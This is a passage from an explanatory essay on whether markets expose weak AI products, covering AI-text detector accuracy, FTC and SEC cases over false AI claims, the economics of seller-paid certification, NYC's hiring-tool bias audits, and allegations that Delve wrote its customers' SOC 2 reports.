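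Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, released its own AI detector within six months of ChatGPT. In 2023, Turnitin said the detector wrongly flagged under 1% of human-written documents, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Vanderbilt University found even that rate too high and switched the detector off that August, estimating that it could have mislabeled about 750 of the 75,000 papers students submitted in 2022.

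Workado, a smaller company, advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model was suited only to academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic AI text, its accuracy was about 53%. The complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, adds that Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

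Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, called the result "a hair better than a coin toss," but whether that is fair depends on how often the detector also flagged human writing. A detector that catches 53% of AI text would be useful if it never flagged human writing, but worthless if it flagged human writing just as often.

### What improved

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older free one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages from four AI models. These are the results when a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI:

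| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little because it flagged almost everything. Pangram was also the cheapest of the commercial products, at about 2.3 cents per AI passage caught, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.8 for GPTZero. Buyers who chose among these products on price would have ended up with the best one, whereas patients who shop on price in Szech's market end up with the worst of the recommended sellers.

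Pangram made no errors on 1,992 passages, but it could still have a small error rate. A detector with a true error rate of 0.15% would have a 5% chance of completing that test without a mistake, and a university using it to check 100,000 human essays would wrongly flag about 150. The passages included novels, news and reviews but no student essays, and Jabarian and Imas did not test Turnitin.

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by established authors, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly every AI passage written from a simple prompt. But when the AI had five samples of an author's work to imitate, they missed 10% to 18% of its passages overall and about a quarter of its scientific passages. A student could supply old essays as samples.

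Pangram attributes its accuracy to a change in training. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company, call their method "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors." They find human texts that the detector wrongly flags, have an AI model write a counterpart to each, and train the detector to tell the two apart. Independent tests support the claim of few false alarms but do not show that this method caused the improvement. GPTZero also raised no false alarms, though Epoch AI describes it as still relying on perplexity and how much perplexity varies within a text.

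Complaints probably helped too. A wrongly accused student knows the detector made a mistake and has good reason to complain, whereas nobody complains about an AI essay that gets a good grade. Sellers therefore face more pressure to reduce false accusations than to catch more cheats. Turnitin's changes fit this pattern. Undark's *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025) reports that the company adjusted its detector so that it would not accuse non-native speakers more often than others, and that the detector now misses much AI writing, partly because it flags text more cautiously.

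### Did buyers move to the better detectors?

Some investment has gone to Pangram, the detector with the best test results. It raised $50 million in December 2026, months after a $9 million round (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI detector Pangram raises $50M from a16z, months after a $9M round*). Its website, *AI Detector*, cites third-party tests and lists Substack, Quora and NewsGuard as customers. A publishing platform has a direct interest in accuracy, because it loses readers if AI spam gets through and writers if it accuses them falsely. But investors are betting on future sales, and the customer list doesn't show how many buyers switched from a weaker product.

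Universities have been slower to act on accuracy. Undark reports that the California State University system paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detector in 2025, bringing its Turnitin spending that year to over $1.1 million. UC Berkeley had a ten-year Turnitin contract worth nearly $1.2 million. Administrators at several California institutions defended their licenses but said they did not use Turnitin in their own courses.

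Colleges paid different prices for Turnitin's software. The Markup (2025) found that California's community colleges, which negotiate as a group, paid more per student than California State University. Cal State paid more than Berkeley, and Berkeley paid more than the City University of New York. If the colleges had talked to each other about the software, they would probably have narrowed these gaps and might also have learned about each other's false alarms.

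Washington State University dropped Turnitin's AI detector because of its errors. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the vice provost, reports that the university ran 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in one term. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written work, that would mean about 1,485 false flags if people wrote all of the work, or about 1,190 if AI wrote a fifth of it. A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards from 2023 to 2025 ended in "not responsible" findings because the detector's output was the only evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, but the university was spending staff time on accusations it could not prove.

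According to the Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, the university cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in the middle of a semester because the subscription was up for renewal. It kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker and endorsed no other AI detector, so Turnitin lost an add-on, but not to a rival.

The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites published research on unreliable detectors, so independent testing reaches some buyers. But Waterloo dropped the tool in September 2025, the same month that Jabarian and Imas described the existing independent studies as out of date. Old results can put buyers off products that have since improved. This is Akerlof's problem again, in which a good seller suffers from the reputation of bad ones.

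Waterloo may still have been right about Turnitin. In a February 2026 journal study summarized by Academic Jobs, a careers site, Turnitin correctly classified 61% of 192 texts and Originality.ai 69%. Both performed poorly on texts that were part human and part AI. The tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI left out such mixed texts, which students produce when they polish their own drafts with a chatbot.

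Other universities left for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Southampton and Newcastle were worried about how Turnitin might use student data. Westminster did mention false positives, but also said that the plagiarism checker was largely ineffective against generative AI. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) cites new contract terms, and Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) describes a review that began with budget cuts. A more accurate detector would not necessarily win back customers who left over data terms or budgets.

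The detector market therefore supports only part of the optimistic case. Outsiders found the faults quickly and some sellers fixed them, but many institutions that had bought early detectors either kept them or gave up on detection.

### Errors the payer can see

A programmer who pays for a coding assistant often learns within minutes whether its code runs, and can switch to another assistant the next month. Markets should work well for errors of this kind. Suppose that one suggestion in ten fails to run and one in a hundred contains a security hole. After 500 suggestions, the programmer has dealt with about 50 failures but may not have noticed any of the five holes. Competition will therefore push sellers to reduce the failures much more than the holes, which may harm other people years later.

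Quick feedback is not enough if the person who receives it doesn't control the purchase. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) describes community colleges that spend millions on chatbots that students say often give inaccurate answers. A student who asks where to find free food on campus can discover a wrong answer the same day, but the college pays for the chatbot.

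A weak product is less likely to survive when the users who pay for it also see its mistakes. Murray reports that Narayanan said in his MIT talk that AI agents meant to shop or browse the web for people lacked the reliability users expected and were "pretty much dead on arrival." Agents have improved greatly since then, and users can notice the improvement through the same quick feedback.

### What regulators have done

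American regulators can punish a false claim about AI even when customers have not noticed it. The FTC polices claims to consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices claims to investors and clients of investment firms. Their cases since 2024 include:

| Company | Claim at issue | Regulator and date | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to guide investments | SEC, March 2024 | $225,000 |
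| Global Predictions | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | SEC, March 2024 | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay | Its chatbot could do the work of a lawyer | FTC, January 2025 | $193,000 |
| Presto Automation | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | SEC, January 2025 | None |
| Workado | Its detector was 98% accurate | FTC, August 2025 | None |

The payments total $593,000. Most of these companies do not publish their revenue, but Evolv, which also settled with the FTC without a fine, takes in that much in about a day and a half. Such sums are unlikely to deter a company whose sales depend on an exaggerated claim. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so its orders mainly restrict what the company does next.

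For 20 years, according to the FTC, Workado may not advertise a detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed order required Workado to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. That description would give buyers something to check, but the order came late. The FTC's complaint challenged statements that were on Workado's website in October 2023, and the order became final only on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

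Sellers who mislead investors can face much worse. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were making by hand. Such cases can expose a weak product, but they depend on what sellers told investors, and customers may have been satisfied with the service.

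Few of the FTC's early AI cases depended on whether a product worked. In September 2024, it announced actions against five companies in Operation AI Comply. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff described three of the five cases as familiar business-opportunity schemes. A fourth case was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews. A December 2024 order banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews.

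The FTC reversed itself a year later. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that Rytr had legitimate uses and that the complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with it. The order also cites the Trump administration's instruction, in its AI Action Plan, to review past FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

Rytr's case did not involve a claim about accuracy, so we can infer little from its reversal about how the FTC will treat sellers like Workado. In the same document, the FTC promises continued action against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and gives DoNotPay as an example. The commissioners had also approved the Workado order 3–0 in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan appeared. Still, the FTC can reopen an order whenever it decides the public interest requires it, so a 20-year order may end early.

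### Conditions for discovery

No single condition determines whether a weak product is exposed. For example, teachers got almost no reliable feedback on whether the detectors were right about individual essays, but researchers still found the detectors' faults because access was open.

| Condition | Speeds discovery | Delays or prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Code fails as soon as the programmer runs it | An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed |
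| Who bears the error | The payer does, or a victim who knows of the error and can complain, such as an accused student | People with no say in the purchase, or who never learn of the error |
| Repeat purchase | Frequent renewals, with a separate price for each feature | A ten-year contract, or a weak feature bundled with a useful one |
| Outside access for testing | Anyone can submit cases with known answers | The vendor restricts access or withholds its results |
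| Liability | A specific claim, and a penalty larger than the profit from it | A vague claim, or an order that costs the seller little |

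## What happens when sellers pay for their own certificates?

A buyer who cannot test a product may rely on a certificate instead. In Zhang and colleagues' model, all certificates were truthful, but few users understood them. Real certificates can also be wrong, and the seller being judged often pays the certifier. AI companies use this arrangement too.

A certificate has to be fairly accurate to keep sound products in a market for lemons. Suppose half of the tools on sale are sound, worth $100,000 to a hospital and costing $80,000 to supply, and the other half are worth $10,000. Without certificates, hospitals will pay at most $55,000, so vendors of sound tools leave. If a certifier passes 90% of the sound tools and 10% of the poor ones, nine in ten certified tools are sound. Hospitals will then pay up to $91,000 for one, and vendors of sound tools stay. But if the certifier passes 30% of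 the poor tools, three in four certified tools are sound. Hospitals will then pay at most $77,500, and vendors of sound tools leave again, even though the certificate still carries some information.

### Why a certifier may reveal only a minimum

A certifier earns money from fees, and the most informative certificate may not bring in the most money. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and can still take a large share of the value of the trade.

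Suppose the value of tools to a buyer is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and an extra copy costs nothing to supply. Without a certifier, every tool sells for the average, $50,000. Now a certifier offers every vendor the same certificate for $49,000. If buyers assume that a tool without one is worthless, every vendor has to buy it. Buyers learn nothing about which tools are better, because all of them are certified. The tools therefore still sell for $50,000, and each vendor keeps $1,000.

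A certifier that published each tool's exact value would earn much less. Its best fee would be $25,000, and only the better half of vendors would pay it, for an average of $12,500 across all vendors. The other half would do better to sell without a certificate at $25,000, the average value of their tools. If some tools were harmful, the certifier would gain by refusing to certify them, since including them would lower the price of every other certified tool. It therefore has a reason to enforce a minimum but not to reveal more.

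In this example the tools already exist, so their quality is fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when sellers can choose how good to make their products, a certifier has to reveal some information about quality, because no seller would pay to build a better tool if a worse one earned the same certificate. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* finds that a monopoly certifier would then give noisy signals of quality.

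Sellers may also prefer certificates that show only that a product passed. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. Labels on American appliances fit this pattern. *Coarse Grades* notes that the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy consumption and expected energy cost.

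### Shopping for a favorable verdict

A seller that can choose among certifiers can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier judges a product correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, and a seller consults three but publishes only the best verdict. All three will reject an unsound product with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, so its seller has about a 49% chance of getting at least one favorable verdict to publish.

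| Raters consulted | Sound products with a favorable verdict | Unsound products with a favorable verdict | Products with a favorable verdict that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 60% |

The extra raters would help buyers if vendors had to publish all three verdicts. If buyers then followed the majority, about 90% of the products they accepted would be sound.

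Shopping for a favorable rating works only if raters disagree. If each rater were right 99% of the time and vendors consulted three raters, 97% of the products with a favorable verdict would still be sound. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this point to explain why credit ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, although issuers of bonds and other assets had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s. They argue that assets had become more complex, which gave issuers a reason to shop for ratings.

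Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, added raters who may lie. In their model, as was typical in practice, an issuer pays only for a rating it chooses to publish, so a rater earns nothing from a bad one. A rater that inflates a rating loses its future business if the investment fails. The rater's judgment is right with probability *e*, a bad investment fails with probability *p*, and the future business is worth *R*. The rater will therefore inflate the rating if

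fee > *e* × *p* × *R*

If half of bad investments visibly fail, a rater that is right 80% of the time and whose future business is worth $1 million will lie only for a fee above $400,000. If only one bad investment in a hundred visibly fails, it will lie for any fee above $8,000. Concern for reputation should therefore keep a certifier of bridges honest much more reliably than a certifier of video-interview scores, whose errors an employer may never discover.

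Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Bolton and colleagues found that two raters are often worse than one, because issuers can then shop for the better rating. The models differ in two assumptions. Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule, and his buyers draw the right conclusions from it. In the other model, raters make no such commitment, and some investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these investors may be pension fund managers, whose pay depends little on how the investments turn out. The school official who buys a weapons scanner is in a similar position.

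The evidence on credit ratings favors the less optimistic model. Bolton and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that corporate bond ratings got worse as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the main rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront, whatever rating they received. In the model, upfront payment removes the reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide ratings they dislike unless the law makes agencies disclose every rating an issuer asks for. An agency that has already been paid may also put less effort into getting the rating right.

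### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organization that certified their privacy practices for a fee. Visitors could not easily tell whether a site would sell their e-mail address or install spyware. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used data from SiteAdvisor to check. This company ran software that visited websites, entered a different e-mail address in every form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

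Edelman matched SiteAdvisor's verdicts to TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). The seal should therefore have made visitors more suspicious, though about 95% of the sites with it passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

Sites that ask for e-mail addresses or offer downloads have more ways to fail such tests and might also be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only these sites, and those with the seal still did worse. He sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the company whose data he used, but he disclosed this and described how the tests worked.

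TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result. If a tenth of applicants send spam, and the certifier rejects 12% of applicants for reasons unrelated to spam, a tenth of its members will send spam. TRUSTe's rules mainly required sites to disclose how they collected and used information, and did not limit how many messages a site could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, generated 485 e-mails a week to a single test address.

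Weak sellers had more to gain from the seal because fewer people trusted them without it. Suppose two websites each have 10,000 visitors a year and earn $10 from every visitor who registers. At a famous site, the seal raises the share who register from 60% to 61%, which is worth $1,000. At an unknown site that sells its users' addresses, the seal raises the share from 20% to 30%, which is worth $10,000. If the seal costs $5,000 a year (TRUSTe charged up to $7,999), only the unknown site will buy it. An honest newcomer might gain just as much, so the certifier still has to distinguish it from the dishonest site. If the dishonest site had to stop selling addresses to get the seal, and that cost it $15,000 a year, it would not apply.

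TRUSTe had little financial reason to set a test that applicants might fail, since a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant (Edelman, 2006). It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change its practices. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years.

If users had known all this, they would have ignored the seal and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later ones could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. But websites can quickly find out what a seal is worth to them by showing it to a random half of their visitors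 and comparing sales.

A stricter privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better than TRUSTe. Only three of the 287 sampled sites with its seal were untrustworthy, about 1%, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified sites could be chance. Its staff examined applicants in more detail, which caused a backlog, and the program eventually closed to new applicants. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so the source of the fee cannot fully explain TRUSTe's results.

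### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Edelman could compare websites with and without a seal but could not change who paid the certifier. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did so for environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

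The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers placed 233 of them at random under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
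- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, and in a narrow band just below it at 73%. The engineers found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

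Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the readings). Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although other samples suggested that those readings were genuine.

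The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, which makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It ordered a plant to close, cut off its utilities, or threatened to do so in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Better audits probably reduced pollution only because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

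Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat readings together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without the threat of a repeat reading, an auditor could simply keep the higher fee. And if plants could still choose whom to hire, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even with repeat readings.

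The bonus for accuracy started a year later. At that point, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize when it started, and something else may have changed at the start of the year.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that over a longer period the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors. Anyone who copies the design, as some proposals for auditing AI companies do, also needs a measurement that a second auditor can repeat. This is possible with a chimney, which two teams can sample with the same equipment. Auditors of a hiring score can all read the vendor's documents, but they can't check the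 score's accuracy unless someone has recorded how people with low scores perform.

### Why Underwriters Laboratories lasted

Some certifiers have built lasting reputations while charging the companies they judge. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), for example, tests electrical and other goods for safety. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history, reports that clients' fees supported the organization and that more than 14 billion UL marks appeared on new products in 1998.

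UL began with fire insurers, who lost money when products failed. At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, fires kept breaking out in a hall lit by 100,000 electric bulbs, and the insurers turned to an electrical inspector, William Henry Merrill. Popular Electronics' *Behind the UL Label* (1955) describes Merrill answering each fire alarm at the fairgrounds and, if the cause was electrical, trying to find the faulty device and work out why it had failed. Two insurers' associations then paid for a testing laboratory, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us*. Equipment makers also helped fund the early experiments, according to Scientific American's UL-sponsored article *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*.

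An insurer has a much stronger reason to pay for tests than a household does. Suppose a faulty heater adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire each year, and a fire costs $200,000. A household with the heater has an expected loss of $200 a year and will probably never have a fire to learn from. An insurer covering 10,000 such households can expect ten extra fires a year, costing $2 million. It can see the pattern in its claims and would gain from a $50,000 test that exposed the fault.

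UL's tests were physical, so other laboratories could repeat them. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes a study of how building columns withstand fire, which UL began with partners around 1910 and published in 1919. Laboratories still use the study's temperature curve for fire tests. If a certified product caught fire, an investigator could often trace the fire to it, and insurers would have had reason to question UL's mark.

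UL gives products a pass or a fail and typically keeps the exact results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*, so buyers learn about as little from its mark as from the certificate in Lizzeri's model. Still, someone buying a lamp mainly needs to know that it won't start a fire, so a mark showing that it meets a minimum standard can be very useful.

The evidence that UL's mark made people safer is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Much of UL's published history comes from UL itself and reports how many products it approved, not how many fires it prevented. But insurers pay for fire damage, so they had a reason to find out if the mark was worthless. TRUSTe's seal had no comparable backer. No insurer pays for the time people spend deleting unwanted e-mail, and someone who starts getting 485 e-mails a week may not know which website passed on their address.

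## What have audits and certificates of AI companies been worth so far?

Insurers had a reason to monitor UL's mark because they paid for fire damage. Job applicants have no comparable power over the software that screens them, so New York City passed a law to protect them. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

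### What a bias audit calculates

The auditor compares how often a tool favors applicants of each sex and race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so it is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

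American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can satisfy the audit requirement by publishing that figure. The law does not require the employer to stop using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Like the earlier hiring audits that Raji and colleagues criticized, these calculations leave out job performance. Software that scored people at random would advance men and women at about the same rate, so with enough applicants its impact ratio would be close to 1, the best possible result. A skills test that identified good workers could easily get a lower ratio.

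The ratio can also miss bias because it compares how many people in each group score above the median, and few employers interview everyone who does. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 540 men and 460 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, about 60 are men and 40 are women, and the ratio is 0.67.

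Combining data from different jobs can also hide bias. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women for one job, and 30% of men and 50% of women for another job with the same number of applicants, the combined ratio is 1, even though the ratio for each job is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that published audits often did not make clear how the auditor had combined the data. Some audits also relied on test data, and many lacked demographic information about applicants.

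Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose an auditor knows the sex of only 600 of 1,000 applicants, and the tool advanced 150 of the 300 known men and 135 of the 300 known women, for a ratio of 0.9. If half of the other 400 were also women, and the tool advanced 100 of those men but only 60 of those women, the true ratio is 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues accounted for this kind of missing data and showed that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

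### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one has to publish an audit, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no posted audit may also use no such tool, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted its audit where nobody can find it. The paper calls this "null compliance," because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that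 don't.

An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. With a 2% chance of that fine, the expected cost of not publishing would be about $11,000. A published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. An employer that suspects a problem may be safest not commissioning an audit.

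The results employers published were mostly favorable. Of the 386 impact ratios in the student investigation's reports, 96% were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. The tools may have been fair to begin with, or vendors may have adjusted them before the audit, which would be a success for the law. But employers with low ratios may also have withheld them. The published figures fit all these explanations, so *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

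Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though not all of it falls under the law. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection of the audits, so a job applicant searching for one evening would find much less. Some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's report at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had finished checking it.

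### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data. The law puts its duties on the employer, but a vendor usually runs the tool and may refuse to share the data the auditor needs. The researchers also concluded from the interviews and public records that industry lobbying had narrowed the legal definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered their tools exempt.

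The experts disagreed about who should count as an independent auditor. The law rules out anyone with a financial stake in the tool or the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. And because the law requires only a table of ratios, an auditor who wants to help a client reduce bias has to sell it something else, such as advice on model design. That advice may do more for applicants than the audit does, but selling it gives the auditor another reason to keep the client happy.

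Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had commented on the city's draft rules, and not every auditor they invited agreed to take part. Their account of the data problem is still credible, because the published reports have the gaps we would expect if it were true.

### How the city enforced the law

Enforcement depended on complaints, but applicants often could not know whether an employer had used a tool that the law covered. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and that 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

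New York City's consumer protection department found one breach in the bias audits that 32 companies had posted. The state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible breaches. City officials had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so none of the 17 possible breaches could be that a tool was too biased to use.

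The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt also report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In January 2026, DLA Piper, an employers' law firm, told employers that they might face more investigations and higher penalties.

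### What a SOC 2 report is

No law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report, but many large customers will not buy from a company without one. The report covers how a company protects the data customers entrust to it, for example by controlling who can log in and by keeping backups, but not whether the company's AI works. Only an independent certified public accountant may write the auditor's opinion. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the security measures worked over a period of months.

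Demand for audit reports spreads from company to company because a certified company is expected to check its own suppliers, which then need certificates too. The Complex Systems podcast episode *Delve into compliance theatre* calls such systems "intentionally viral." This can spread good practice, but it can also create customers who want the document and care little about the examination behind it.

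Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold to this market. It promised that AI agents would do most of the work and get companies through SOC 2 and similar standards in days. It had more than 500 customers when it raised $32 million in 2025, according to *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*, an announcement by its lead investor, Insight Partners. Several customers were AI companies, including Lovable, whose product writes software.

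### The allegations against Delve

In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that a company spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve acknowledged accidentally publishing a document with links to draft reports, but denied any fraud. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of the customers published an analysis of the leaked files. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), describes who should write each part of a SOC 2 report and alleges that Delve wrote much of its customers' reports itself.

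| Part of the report | Who should write it | What DeepDelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The independent CPA | Delve wrote it in advance |
| Management's statement that the report is accurate | The company | The company signed a template |
| Description of the company's systems and security | The company | Delve supplied nearly all of it, and the company added a few paragraphs and diagrams |
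| Security measures, with tests and results | The company lists the measures, and the CPA writes the tests and results | Delve wrote the tests and results in advance |

Of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. This is weak evidence by itself, because compliance companies commonly use templates. Identical findings are harder to explain this way. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports stated that no customer had left the audited company during the audit period, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted former customers' data. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers, independently of the others, the probability that all 259 lost none would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million. With a 99% chance each, it would still be only about 7%.

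But these were drafts, which can contain placeholder text that an auditor later replaces. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms simply signed what Delve gave them. Anyone with access to the signed reports and the auditors' working papers could check this by comparing them with the drafts.

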